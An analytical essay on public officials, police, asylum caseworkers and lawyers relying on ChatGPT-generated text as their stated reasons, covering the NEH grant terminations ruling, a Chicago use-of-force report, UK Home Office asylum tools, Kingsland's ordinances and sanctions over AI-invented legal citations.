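Fox copied ChatGPT's answers word for word into a spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale" and combined them with the staff's ratings to make the final lists. He sent the lists to McDonald without mentioning ChatGPT. McDonald later testified that he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing grants to terminate.

McDonald did not know where the reasons came from and took them at face value. On 1 April, he wrote to Fox that when the rationale made clear that a project had no DEI component, there was "no justification for canceling the project's funding" and DOGE should let it continue. In the same email he conceded, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

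The column gave a reader something to dispute, which is one purpose of written reasons. The objection failed because the decisions didn't depend on the column in the way McDonald assumed. A "Yes" ruled a grant out, since Cavanaugh agreed that a grant related to DEI could not go on the list of grants to keep, but a "No" gave little protection. McMahon counts 1,057 grants that DOGE ended as DEI, which leaves several hundred others that it ended because the Biden administration had awarded them. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived, most of them archival projects such as the papers of George Washington and Albert Einstein.

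Lumbroso's test was that a recorded reason should state what would have reversed the decision. Here the opposite finding appeared in the same column, but it reversed very few decisions. Staff ratings also contributed to the DEI label, so the 1,057 figure doesn't show how many grants were lost because of ChatGPT alone.

The grantees saw none of this. They received a form letter that did not discuss their projects or mention DEI. It said that the grant no longer served the agency's priorities, that it "materially fails to comply" with the grant agreement, and that NEH was redirecting its money to further the president's agenda. DOGE staff had drafted the letter, and Fox sent it from an email address outside NEH. In one message he reported delivering notices for 1,208 grants to organizations that night.

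Each letter ended with "/s/ Michael McDonald". McDonald had not typed it, and presumed that someone at DOGE had. He testified that he was "the final decider", but he couldn't explain why some grants were on the list to keep and similar ones were not. McMahon did not believe him, and called his name on the letters a "fig leaf" for a decision that DOGE had made.

This goes further than rubber-stamping, because McDonald did not sign the letter himself. ChatGPT supplied many of the reasons, DOGE made the decision, supplied the letter and signed it, and McDonald's only part was to let DOGE use his name.

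### How ChatGPT's part came to light

Nobody could have discovered from the letters that ChatGPT was involved, even with a text detector, because the grantees never received any text it had written.

When the plaintiffs sued in May 2025, the government first produced 27 documents as the complete record of the decision. None of them mentioned keyword searches or AI, or showed what DOGE had done. In July, McMahon, who didn't yet know about ChatGPT, suspended the terminations while the case continued. In December, she ruled that the record was plainly incomplete because it didn't explain how anyone had chosen the grants. She then overruled the government's objections to producing DOGE's files and to letting lawyers question the officials, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's running summary of the case, *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

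About 3,700 more documents followed in January 2026, including the spreadsheet that contained the prompt. Fox, Cavanaugh, Wolfson and McDonald gave evidence late that month. The plaintiffs made the material public on 6 March, eleven months after the letters went out.

National associations had to sue in federal court, and a judge had to order disclosure repeatedly, before anyone found out who or what had written the reasons. A single applicant who suspects that AI wrote the reasons for refusing a permit has little hope of getting such disclosure.

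### The ruling of May 2026

On 7 May 2026, McMahon declared the terminations unlawful on three grounds.

DOGE had no authority to end the grants. Congress gave power over NEH's awards to the agency's chair, and no statute gives DOGE any. Lawyers call an act that exceeds the actor's legal powers *ultra vires*.

The terminations also violated the First Amendment. The government may choose what to say in its own name, but NEH's grants pay for other people's scholarship, and the government may not withdraw that support because it dislikes their viewpoint. McMahon found that DOGE had cancelled grants for this reason when it associated projects with DEI or the previous administration.

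Finally, DOGE had denied grantees the equal protection of the law by using race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to choose which grants to cancel. One grant was for a documentary about the Colfax massacre of 1873, in which white attackers killed Black residents of a Louisiana town. ChatGPT had classed it as DEI because the event "significantly impacted Black civil rights". Fox agreed under oath, saying the film was "focused on a singular race".

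None of these grounds depends on the use of AI. If Fox had written every rationale himself, DOGE would still have lacked authority, and the reasons would still have singled out viewpoints and races. His keyword list, which he made without ChatGPT, was part of the evidence of discrimination. A properly appointed chair who used ChatGPT to sort grants by a neutral and lawful criterion would not have broken any of the three rules, although the decisions might have been challenged for other reasons.

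ChatGPT made the case easier to prove. Officials who discriminate rarely record it grant by grant. In the column Fox had compiled to justify the terminations, McMahon found hundreds of entries in which the only stated reason for the DEI label was that a project concerned a particular race, sex or other protected group. The column became some of the strongest evidence against the terminations.

#### "It was ChatGPT"

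The government argued that if anyone had classified grants by viewpoint, ChatGPT had. Fox described its answers as an "intermediary step". McMahon replied that the government could not be separated from ChatGPT, because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers. She reasoned that when officials adopt a model's classifications in their official acts, those classifications become the government's own for constitutional purposes. She added that lawyers punished for citing cases that AI had invented could have offered the same excuse.

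The officials tried to blame the machine, the reverse of a "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for a machine's failure. If their argument had succeeded, any agency could have escaped a discrimination claim by having its staff use a chatbot to make their decisions.

McMahon also found no evidence that Fox or Cavanaugh had meaningfully reviewed whether the rationales made sense. Neither Fox nor the government could name a case in which Fox had read ChatGPT's reason, disagreed with it and spared the grant.

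A reviewer who had been reading the rationales would have questioned some of them. One tied Roman law to DEI, and McDonald rejected several as soon as he saw them. The lack of overrulings therefore suggests that no reviewer was reading them, though it would prove little if the rationales had been sound. The result did not depend on the finding about review. Careful scrutiny of each rationale would not have given DOGE the authority it lacked, and might have made the discrimination look more deliberate.

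#### What the ruling changed, and the appeal

McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the termination notices and barred it from ending the same grants again on similar grounds. She did not order it to pay anyone immediately, because claims for money due under a grant may belong in a different court. NEH can still end a grant for lawful reasons specific to that grant.

The government appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit on 6 July 2026, and the case was still open in late August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The associations are separately appealing McMahon's earlier dismissal of some of their claims. *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026), a notice from the American Council of Learned Societies, describes these claims as being about closed NEH offices and programs and gives 29 May as the date for argument.

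The appeals judges may never reach the question of ChatGPT. The government argued before McMahon that the whole dispute was about contracts and belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. If the appeals judges accept that argument, they could overturn the ruling on that basis alone. Even if the ruling stands, a district court's decision does not bind other courts, though its answer to the "it was ChatGPT" defense is simple enough that other judges may well adopt it.

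### The legal duty to give reasons

McMahon did not decide whether ChatGPT's sentences could satisfy an agency's duty to explain itself. In the United States, that duty comes mainly from the Administrative Procedure Act, under which courts can set aside "arbitrary and capricious" decisions. The plaintiffs raised claims under the Act, but McMahon left them undecided because recent emergency orders from the Supreme Court had cast doubt on whether a district court could hear them, and because winning them would have given the plaintiffs nothing more.

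She did set out what the duty requires, since she had relied on it when ordering the government to complete the record. An agency must examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation for what it does. Courts judge the decision by the reasons the agency relied on at the time, and lawyers may not supply better ones later. The reasons must also be the real ones. In 2019, the Supreme Court refused to accept the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census, because the evidence showed that officials had contrived it. The Court held that the law requires "genuine justifications for important decisions" so that judges and the public can scrutinize the reasons.

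The DEI column and the form letter fail these requirements in different ways. The column existed before the terminations, and for many grants it stated something close to the real reason for termination. Its weakness is that Fox relied only on a brief description of each grant, even though the applications were available in NEH's files.

The letter is worse, although McMahon attributes it to DOGE's staff and not to ChatGPT. It accused more than a thousand grantees of failing to comply with their agreements, though nobody had investigated whether this was true. It also omitted DOGE's actual reason for cancelling most of the grants, so a grantee who disproved the accusation would still not have got the grant back.

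Language models can also undermine the rule that reasons must date from the time of the decision. The rule is based on the assumption that officials who must write something down before acting will usually write what they are thinking. A model's explanation can be on file before anyone signs, and so satisfy the rule, without recording anyone's thinking.

Courts can respond by treating the prompt as part of the record. Fox's prompt, which included the words "at all" and lacked a definition, revealed more than any of the answers. But a court can only examine a prompt that somebody has kept, and Fox's survived because he had pasted it into a spreadsheet.

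### Whether an official can adopt a model's reasons

DOGE used ChatGPT so carelessly that almost nobody would defend it as a way of giving reasons. A harder case is an official who has the authority to decide, reads the whole file, gets a draft from a model, checks it and signs. Legal scholars and judges have long argued about drafting by other people, and some of their arguments support this practice while others count against it.

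In *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* (2019), the legal scholar Frank Pasquale argued that due process depends on people giving explanations to other people, and that accountability requires a responsible person to put the reasons into words. By this argument, a model's text can't count as an official's reasons, however sensible it is.

The argument rests on what it means to give a reason. An official who writes "I refuse this because the budget is unrealistic" claims to have held that view, can be questioned about it, and will look inconsistent if the next applicant gets a grant with the same budget. ChatGPT takes on none of these commitments. If a grantee had asked it what it meant by DEI when it classified the house in Albany, it would have composed a new answer, without reliable access to whatever had produced the old one. An official who signs ChatGPT's text can be blamed for it, but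 the signature doesn't make the text an account of what the official thought.

One objection is that this would also condemn the ordinary drafting that clerks and junior officials do for their superiors. Pasquale's side can answer that these drafters can be called to explain what they wrote. That difference justifies more suspicion of a model's draft, but it doesn't obviously show that an official could never make one their own.

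The opposing view is that a draft's origin doesn't matter, only what the official does with it. American courts already treat some borrowed reasons this way. In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), a trial judge had asked the winning side's lawyer to draft the detailed findings. The Supreme Court criticized judges who copy such drafts uncritically, but it accepted these findings as the judge's own. The judge had first written a memorandum of the essential findings, let the losing side respond to the lawyer's draft, and then issued a version that differed from it considerably.

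An official could use a model in much the same way by settling the decision and its main grounds, getting a draft, testing it against the file and rewriting what doesn't hold. One safeguard would be missing. In *Anderson*, the losing side's lawyer had every incentive to find faults in the draft before the judge signed it. A refused applicant usually sees the reasons only afterwards, so the official would have to do the fault-finding alone, on text that is fluent and agrees with the decision. (Judges who have models draft their rulings face the same difficulty.)

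The adoption view also makes it hard to distinguish real scrutiny from later agreement. Fox stood by ChatGPT's reasons when lawyers questioned him, and may have meant it. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, people shown GPT-4's suggested labels moved toward them and felt more confident. If an official's sincere agreement were enough for adoption, nearly any generated text would qualify.

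The two views therefore call for different evidence.

| | Only a person's own reasons count | An official may adopt a draft |
|---|---|---|
| What has to be shown | The official formed these reasons without the model | The official checked the draft against the file and was prepared to reject it |
| Evidence that would help | Notes from before the model was used; an explanation given without the text at hand | The prompt and first draft; signs that the official opened the file; corrections and rejected drafts |
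| Evidence that is too weak | A signature | A signature, or agreement expressed afterwards |

The NEH terminations fail under both. Apart from his keyword matches, Fox had no reasons for cancelling individual grants before ChatGPT supplied them. He could not point to any ChatGPT answer he had corrected or rejected, and he had never opened the applications.

For everyday decisions, the adoption view seems the more workable of the two. A ban on drafting help would be hard to enforce, and it would exclude officials who think carefully but write badly. However, outsiders can rarely obtain the evidence that the adoption view requires. Courts normally presume that officials have done their jobs properly, and since *United States v. Morgan* (1941) they have been reluctant to let anyone question officials about how they reached a decision. They make exceptions where there are strong signs of bad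 faith or where the record contains too little explanation. The NEH plaintiffs got their testimony because the government's 27 documents contained almost none. If an agency filed a neat, model-written rationale for every decision from the start, it would look much more as though it had followed proper procedure, and a court would have less reason to ask who had read the rationales.

If an agency wants courts to keep presuming that its officials did their jobs, it could routinely save the prompts, drafts and edits and disclose them with the decision.

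Careful checking would also use up much of the time that the model saves. At ten minutes per grant, barely enough to skim an application, one person would have needed about 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks, to check ChatGPT's answers on all 1,162 descriptions. The first termination notices went out less than three weeks after Fox and Cavanaugh's first meeting at NEH.

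## Use-of-force reports, asylum decisions and city ordinances

In Chicago, a body camera filmed an immigration agent giving ChatGPT a brief sentence of description and several images, and asking it to compile a narrative for a report. Judge Sara Ellis described the video in a two-sentence footnote to a 223-page opinion, as Lauer (2025) reports in *ICE agents using AI ‘may explain the inaccuracy of these reports’*. The opinion came from a lawsuit that protesters, clergy and journalists had brought against the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) over its agents' use of tear gas, pepper balls and other force during an immigration crackdown in the autumn of 2025. Ellis restricted the agents' use of force in November and issued the opinion later that month to explain why.

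### A use-of-force report from one sentence and some images

Officers who use force generally have to justify it in writing, and their explanation helps determine whether the force was lawful. American courts ask whether the force was objectively reasonable from the position of an officer at the scene, without the benefit of hindsight. To judge that, they need to know what the officer saw, what the officer took it to mean and what happened first.

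Ian Adams, a criminologist whom Lauer quotes, points out that courts need "the specific thoughts of that specific officer". One sentence and some pictures contain very little of those thoughts. Adams thinks asking a model to write the narrative from so little is begging it to make up facts.

The order of events would be especially easy for a model to get wrong. *Federal agents engaged in widespread misrepresentations to justify use of force* (Rivera, Markoff and colleagues, 2025) describes several incidents from Ellis's opinion, including one in the Brighton Park neighborhood on 4 October. Ellis found from the footage that protesters started throwing things only after an agent had pushed someone to the ground and agents had released tear gas and pepper balls. Photographs of the thrown objects and the gas would look the same whichever came first. A model writing a justification from those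 photographs would have to guess the order, and it would probably put the threat before the force because most such reports do.

Ellis did not say that ChatGPT had written the Brighton Park report, and agents can write false reports without its help. After an incident outside an immigration facility in Broadview on 26 September, one agent reported that protesters were "becoming increasingly hostile". The video shows them simply standing at least 30 feet away when agents first fired. The agent's phrase could have come from a model or from an agent who had used it many times before.

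Ellis wrote that using ChatGPT "may explain the inaccuracy of these reports". She treated it as a further reason to doubt the agents, even though an agent who lets a model fill in the details may not know that the result is false. A use-of-force report is supposed to be first-hand testimony, so an agent who submits a model's guess as testimony has misled the reader even if the guess is right.

DHS has maintained that all its agents' actions were justified and lawful. It did not answer Lauer's questions, and it was unclear whether the department had any policy on agents' use of AI. By the end of November 2025, an appeals court had suspended Ellis's order while the government appealed.

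### Police software and the missing first draft

Some police departments buy software that drafts reports for an officer to edit and sign. Products from the body-camera maker Axon and its competitors mostly work from the camera's audio. According to Lauer, the companies say programs that use the images don't work well enough yet.

An audio recording is a much better starting point than a single sentence, but it also lacks what the officer saw. If an officer shouts "stop resisting", the recording contains those words whether or not anyone was resisting, and a model may write that someone was. The officer is supposed to correct a false statement like this, but may benefit from leaving it in.

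Checking what an officer corrected requires the model's first draft. In 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that Axon's report-writing software, Draft One, did not save these drafts. Suppose the model wrote that a man raised his hands, and the signed report says he raised his fists. A defense lawyer with both versions could ask about the change, but a lawyer with only the signed report wouldn't know there was one. And if an officer blamed the software for a mistake, nobody could check the draft to see whether that was true.

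A 2025 California law, Senate Bill 524, deals with both problems. Since January 2026, the state's police agencies have had to label any report that AI wrote fully or partly, and name the program. The officer must sign to confirm that they have reviewed the report and that its facts are true. The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the program and which footage the program used. Utah also requires labels. Katie Kinsey of New York University's Policing Project suggested to Lauer that federal agencies could start with a similar rule.

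If the draft and the signed report are identical, a court still can't tell from them whether the officer read a good draft carefully or didn't read it at all, so it has to use the footage to decide. The law also depends on officers using software that their agency controls, because an officer who privately pastes a description into ChatGPT leaves no draft for the agency to keep. The law covers only California's own police, so it would not have applied to a federal agent even if the Chicago incident had happened in Los Angeles.

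### What the asylum tools write

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, gives the caseworkers who decide asylum claims two AI tools. Officially, neither tool decides a claim or writes the reasons for a decision. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses claimants' interview transcripts, which can be 50 pages or longer. Asylum Policy Search is a chat tool that finds and summarizes the department's notes on conditions in other countries.

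Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published on 12 October 2026, reports that both tools run on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. All asylum decision-makers have had the policy tool since July 2025 and the summaries since April 2026. The group, which campaigns on digital rights, wants the Home Office to suspend both.

A summary of an interview can change the justification a caseworker writes. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, stress that both tools generate new text instead of only retrieving existing text. Suppose a woman mentions once, on page 31 of the transcript, that the police sent her away when she reported her husband, and the summary omits this. The policy tool then correctly summarizes a country note that says the police usually help. A caseworker who relies on the two summaries will refuse the claim on the grounds that she could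 have gone to the police. The caseworker will have written every word of the refusal, and it will look reasonable to anyone who hasn't read page 31.

The Home Office says this can't happen if caseworkers do their jobs. In *Asylum* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, Norris, the minister then responsible, said that caseworkers must read all the evidence before they decide a claim. In October, a spokesperson told WIRED that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that the tools "cannot be used in isolation". Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) includes this reply and adds that the official inspector of borders and immigration has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing next year's inspections.

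#### How many summaries the Home Office checked

Open Rights Group and two members of Parliament spent six months getting answers from the Home Office through eleven written questions, letters to ministers and freedom of information requests. They learned that subject experts had checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026, which Open Rights Group estimates was about 0.3% of the total.

That percentage is rough because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, uses the department's average of 17,515 cases a month, or about 70,000 in four months. If the tool summarized every case, the 203 summaries the experts checked were 0.3% of the total. If it summarized only one case in seven, they were about 2%.

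According to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, 22% of the 203 summaries checked failed a first assessment. Experts then rechecked 56 summaries and failed 30 of them, or 15% of the original sample. If the experts chose the 203 summaries at random, the true failure rate is roughly 10% to 20%, whatever share of the total the sample represents.

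Open Rights Group compares these figures with the 9% of summaries that specialists rejected in a 2024 pilot, but the two standards differ. In the pilot, specialists rejected summaries that were inaccurate or incomplete. Since the rollout, a summary fails if it is not useful for getting to know the case or if it scores 2 or below for factual consistency. Illingworth points out that experts also score whether it includes the most important facts from the interview, but that a low score for this can't make it fail. The newer test is therefore stricter about usefulness but more lenient about omissions, which a caseworker is least likely to notice.

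A more important difference is that, in the pilot, specialists checked every summary and removed the bad ones before caseworkers could use them. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes this check and reports that the decisions of caseworkers with summaries did about as well in quality reviews as those of caseworkers without them. The rollout has no such check, so that reassuring result comes from a safer system than the one now in use.

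The policy tool is checked even less. In April, Norris told Parliament that expert testing of it was continuing. By August a new minister, Anna Turley, had confirmed that the testing had stopped.

#### Whether caseworkers read the transcript

None of these figures directly measures whether caseworkers read the evidence, but the pilot's review times are indirect evidence. Caseworkers with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average, which implies that a review took about 49 minutes instead of 72. Illingworth argues that a summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces reading the transcript. If so, the saving contradicts the assurance that caseworkers still read everything.

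The 23 minutes saved do not show whether caseworkers read the whole transcript. People often read a long document faster when they already know the outline, and caseworkers told the evaluators that they used the summary to refresh their memory of a case. They may have read the whole transcript once and skipped a second reading. But a caseworker who skimmed it the first time would also save 23 minutes, and the pilot relied on caseworkers to log their own work.

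The evaluators asked 11 caseworkers about relying too much on the summaries, and none felt that a summary had influenced a decision. This is weak evidence that the summaries had no influence, given how much a model's suggestions swayed confident people in Schroeder and colleagues' labeling experiment.

The low number of complaints is harder to explain away. Caseworkers can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. If the tool produced even 10,000 summaries in that time and 15% were unfit for use, caseworkers would have received about 1,500 bad ones. Illingworth cautions that people underuse any voluntary reporting channel, and busy caseworkers may well notice a mistake without reporting it. Still, seven reports would be surprisingly few if most caseworkers were comparing the summaries with the transcripts. Checking is also laborious, because the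 summaries in the pilot didn't cite the relevant parts of the transcript. The designers left out these references to keep the tool simple.

The claimant is the person most likely to notice that something is missing. Claimants may correct the record of their interview, but Illingworth reports that they may not see the summary of it, and Turley confirmed in August that the Home Office does not specifically tell them about its use of AI. A legal opinion that Open Rights Group commissioned in March 2026 identified possible breaches of data protection law if claimants can't correct mistakes in these summaries. The Electronic Immigration Network reports that the opinion also raised issues of procedural fairness and equality law, and that Open Rights Group expects it to help claimants challenge the decisions in their cases.

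#### Who writes the refusal letters

The Home Office says that caseworkers decide, and its evaluation describes them using the policy tool at the "decision-writing stage", where it saved about 25 minutes of research per case. So a caseworker may have AI-written text about the claimant's country open while writing the decision. Nobody has published figures on how much of that text ends up in the decision letters.

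The department has also wanted AI to help with the letters themselves. In an earlier parliamentary answer, *Asylum* (Norris, 2025), the minister said the department was working on "an asylum letter writing assistant for caseworkers", but did not say what it would draft or when caseworkers would get it. Open Rights Group's findings concern the other two tools, so they are not evidence that a model writes refusals.

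One asylum refusal letter has raised suspicion that the Home Office used AI. A Moroccan woman who had fled with her child said that her husband would kill her if they returned. The Home Office refused her claim, citing a July 2021 country note as evidence that Morocco offered women in her position enough protection. A senior judge found that the note had probably never existed, according to *Une Marocaine demande l'asile, Londres lui oppose un rapport fantôme* (2026), a news report by Betty de G. The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use* covers the same ruling.

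Language models are known to invent references, so the suspicion is reasonable. But it remains an allegation, because a caseworker could also have misremembered a title or copied a mistake from an older letter. The case is better evidence that nobody checked the reference. The Home Office designed the policy tool so that caseworkers would need to open the full country note, and a caseworker who tried to open this one would have found that it did not exist, whether or not AI wrote the reference.

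### Kingsland's ordinances

Most of what outsiders know about the asylum tools' work comes from ministers' descriptions. In Kingsland, Georgia, a city of about 20,000 people, a reporter obtained the city manager's actual conversations with ChatGPT. Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), by Steven Hsieh, is based on the ChatGPT history of Lee Spell, city manager since 2014, which contains 1,974 sessions from November 2023 to September 2026.

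In December 2025, Spell heard talk of a data center coming to Kingsland, which had no building standards for one. He found regulations that DeKalb, another Georgia county, had proposed, and on 23 December he told ChatGPT to rewrite them as an ordinance for Kingsland, which it drafted in under a minute. ChatGPT wrote and edited most of the ordinance, including its noise and water standards and its preamble, where a council usually explains why it is acting. Before the vote, one council member praised the work without knowing "who put it together". The council passed the ordinance three to none on 9 March 2026.

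The AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026) summarizes other examples from the logs. ChatGPT wrote a policy on pregnant workers in about 15 seconds. A single prompt produced a policy against discrimination, which passed four days later with only the contact details changed. Some text went onto the council's agenda after sessions as short as three minutes. Nobody told the council that ChatGPT was involved, and the city has no written policy on using AI.

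Spell told Hsieh that a person reviews every ordinance, and that the city will use ChatGPT's text as written if it needs no editing. Both can be true because a reviewer may read a draft and find nothing to change.

The AI Governance Institute treats the three-minute sessions as evidence against the claim that the text was reviewed. The sessions don't prove much by themselves, because a log records when someone typed into ChatGPT, and Spell could have read the text afterwards in another program or on paper. The vote on the data center ordinance came 76 days after the first draft, which left ample time to read it.

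The content of the ordinance is stronger evidence. Downing (2026) reports in *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* that it named a zoning district that Kingsland apparently doesn't have. The city's water superintendent did not recognize one of its fees and called another a mistake. These errors tested the review just as planted ones would have. Someone who knew the city's zoning map, or who had sent the draft to the water department, should have caught them. Either nobody reviewed those passages or the reviewer missed errors that a local expert could see immediately.

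Small cities copied one another's ordinances long before ChatGPT, and a person adapting DeKalb's text by hand could also have left in a district that exists only in DeKalb. But hasty copying by hand often leaves visible signs, such as another county's name or clauses that don't fit together. ChatGPT produces a clean text with Kingsland's name throughout, and the council member who praised the ordinance evidently assumed that someone had put real work into it.

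Because Kingsland has a small staff, Spell often does the work of a lawyer, a grant writer and a press officer, and he told Hsieh that ChatGPT gave him more time to supervise construction projects. He used a free account, which limited his access to OpenAI's more capable models. A better model might have made fewer mistakes about zoning law in general, but someone would still have had to tell it which districts and fees Kingsland has.

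#### Explaining the missed hearing

After the ordinance passed, a landowner applied to rezone nearly 700 acres for an industrial park that could include data centers. Residents objected, and it emerged that Spell had not held a public hearing that Georgia law required. While drafting emails to angry residents, Spell told ChatGPT to "reword this without sound like we broke the law", according to *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT* by the journalist Joe Wilkins (2026).

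The city also published a notice in which Spell apologized for an "unintentional procedural oversight", according to News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026). The city proposed suspending the ordinance for 90 days, during which staff would accept no data center applications. The council later rescinded the ordinance.

Residents were asking whether the city had followed the law, and Spell asked for wording that would steer them away from the answer. Someone who read only the emails could not have known he had asked for this. The prompt doesn't prove that the oversight was deliberate. Spell may have believed it was an honest mistake and wanted to avoid sounding guilty, and a human press officer might have made the same edit.

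### One video, 203 checks and 1,974 sessions

The three cases came to light in different ways, and this limits what each can show about how common the practice is.

| | How it came to light | What it shows about frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Use-of-force report | Body-camera video in a lawsuit | At least one agent did it |
| Asylum summaries | Parliamentary questions, ministers' letters and information requests | Every caseworker has the tools, and 15% to 22% of the checked summaries failed |
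| Kingsland's ordinances | One official's exported ChatGPT history | How often one person used one account |

The video is the best evidence of how a particular report was written, because it shows the agent giving ChatGPT the sentence and the images. But it doesn't show how often agents do this. The plaintiffs' lawyers had footage of selected confrontations, and no footage would show an agent writing a report after switching off the camera. DHS could get a better estimate by asking its agents or searching the records of its computers and phones.

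The asylum figures cover a whole national system, but they measure the quality of the summaries, not how many caseworkers decide a claim without reading the transcript. The Home Office could find out by recording, with caseworkers' knowledge, whether they open the transcript and how long they keep it open. It could also give some caseworkers a training case whose summary contains a deliberate mistake and see who notices.

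Spell's history averages nearly 60 sessions a month, and readers can use it to trace a law from the first prompt to the vote, but it is much less useful as a guide to other cities. Hsieh sent more than 150 requests to over 120 local governments. Some cited legal privileges and refused, many were still searching, and a few sent screenshots of a handful of chats. Only Spell handed over everything. Officials who let a model do more of their thinking than Spell did, or who had more to hide, would have had good reason to refuse. More than 40% of American public employees used AI at work in 2025, according to a Gallup survey cited by Transformer, but that figure does not separate people who have a model tidy up an email from people who have it write a law.

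## Lawyers and judges who signed AI-written text

Nobody in Kingsland had to vouch for the ordinance ChatGPT wrote, but American courts require lawyers to vouch for every brief, the written argument for one side of a case, by signing it. Courts can punish the signer if the brief's contents turn out to be false. Judges also sign their rulings, which should contain the actual reasons for their decisions. In 2025, material invented by AI tools turned up in signed briefs and rulings, and in some of the explanations lawyers gave for it.

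### What a lawyer certifies by signing

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who files a document certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that its legal arguments rest on existing law or a reasonable case for changing it. The lawyer must at least read the cases the document cites. Federal appeals courts have a similar rule. In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), an order disciplining two immigration lawyers, the Ninth Circuit explains that lawyers break the rules when they sign and file false material, not when they or their staff use a model to draft it.

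This promise is narrower than a peer reviewer's. A lawyer argues for a client and need not believe the argument or have thought of it. Law firms have always let junior staff write briefs for someone else to sign. But the Ninth Circuit requires the signer to "read and reason", and checking that the cited cases exist isn't enough. The judges also refer to an older California rule that lets lawyers use an unlicensed assistant's draft if they merge it into their own work, which they can't do without reading the cases. This is close to the view that an official may adopt a model's reasons after testing them.

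A court can check in a minute whether a case exists, but it has hardly any way to test whether the lawyer reasoned about it. A model may also cite a real case and misstate what it decided, an error that is less visible than an invented case and that a reader can easily mistake for poor legal reasoning. *Beyond the Mirage* (2026), an article from the New York State Bar Association, describes a patent case in which someone told ChatGPT to write as a judge, deny the other side's motion and supply case law for a particular proposition. ChatGPT cited a real case and attributed favorable but false statements to it.

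Researchers who tested AI legal research tools in 2024 found errors in 17% to 33% of answers. If a brief relies on ten unchecked answers, each with an independent 17% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or about 84%. Today's tools may well do better, but the error rate would have to be far lower before a lawyer could safely skip checking the answers.

A judge who suspects a violation usually issues an order to show cause, which describes the conduct and requires the lawyer to explain, by a deadline, why the court should not impose a penalty. This explanation is also a required justification, and an unusually personal one, because only the lawyer can say what the lawyer did. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Self-Represented Plaintiff Files Lawsuit, Court Spots AI-Hallucinated Citations* reproduces a Florida ruling in which the judges noticed that someone else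 had apparently signed a lawyer's answer to such an order. In future cases of this kind, they will require the lawyer to sign personally.

Some judges now also want a statement about AI. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, Judge Cronan, a federal judge in New York, requires lawyers to disclose any use of AI and certify that they personally reviewed the filing for accuracy. New York's state courts have a looser rule, in effect since June 2026, that lets lawyers use AI without disclosing it, but individual judges can adopt a model rule requiring lawyers to check for fictitious cases. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court based in New Orleans, saw no need for a special rule because it could already punish misuse of AI under its existing rules.

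This kind of certificate repeats a promise the lawyer already makes by signing the brief, and a lawyer who signs a brief without reading it can do the same with the certificate. Still, lawyers often blame a junior colleague's secret use of AI, and the best argument for the certificate is that it gives them a reason to ask how a brief was written before they file it.

### Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue

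In June 2025, the lawyer Steven Feldman filed a brief asking a federal court in New York to dismiss a toy company's trademark suit against his client, Affable Avenue. Judge Katherine Polk Failla recounts the case in her opinion in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*. At least thirteen of the cases in the brief did not exist, and eight real ones did not contain the words Feldman quoted from them. Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, noticed this within two days and urged Feldman to withdraw the brief. Feldman blamed the errors on losing access to a legal database and asked MacMull to check a new draft. He also falsely claimed that he had already told the court about the problem. MacMull then told the court himself, and Failla issued an order to show cause.

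Feldman's answer arrived a day late. It quoted *Fahrenheit 451* at length and compared lawyers to the scribes of the ancient library of Ashurbanipal, who carried the stylus as a "sacred trust". A commentator at Above the Law, a legal news site, disliked the ornate writing but thought the letter was a good template for explaining such a mistake.

Three days later Feldman sent the court another letter, whose first paragraph was a single ungrammatical sentence nine lines long. Failla wrote in an order of 18 July 2025 that this change of style had made her examine his earlier answer more closely. In that answer, Feldman contrasted his own honesty with the conduct of the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case about citations that ChatGPT had invented. He appeared to quote the ruling in *Mata*, but the words were not in it. Failla found them through Google in a law firm's article about the case.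 At this stage she only suspected that a model had drafted the answer, and she wrote that it would be "unacceptable" if Feldman had used one without checking the quotations.

In August, two weeks before a scheduled hearing on his conduct, Feldman filed a proposed reply brief that cited another nonexistent case. The nonexistent case appeared in place of a real New York decision that he had cited correctly in an earlier filing.

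Failla questioned Feldman under oath. He insisted that he had written the scribes letter himself and had used AI, Google's NotebookLM, only to review its content. He also said that he had put the original brief through three rounds of review by AI programs and had never fully checked the citations himself. If so, he had relied on AI to find mistakes that AI had made. Failla believed only parts of his account.

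In February 2026, Failla found, as she had suspected, that Feldman had relied on AI to draft his answer. The evidence was circumstantial. The letter had far fewer grammatical errors than his other writing and a tone unlike any of it, and his explanation for the false *Mata* quotation made no sense. Style alone would have been weak evidence, since a colleague could have edited the letter. But Failla had samples of Feldman's writing from the same week, a quotation she could trace, and his answers under oath, none of which are available to a text detector.

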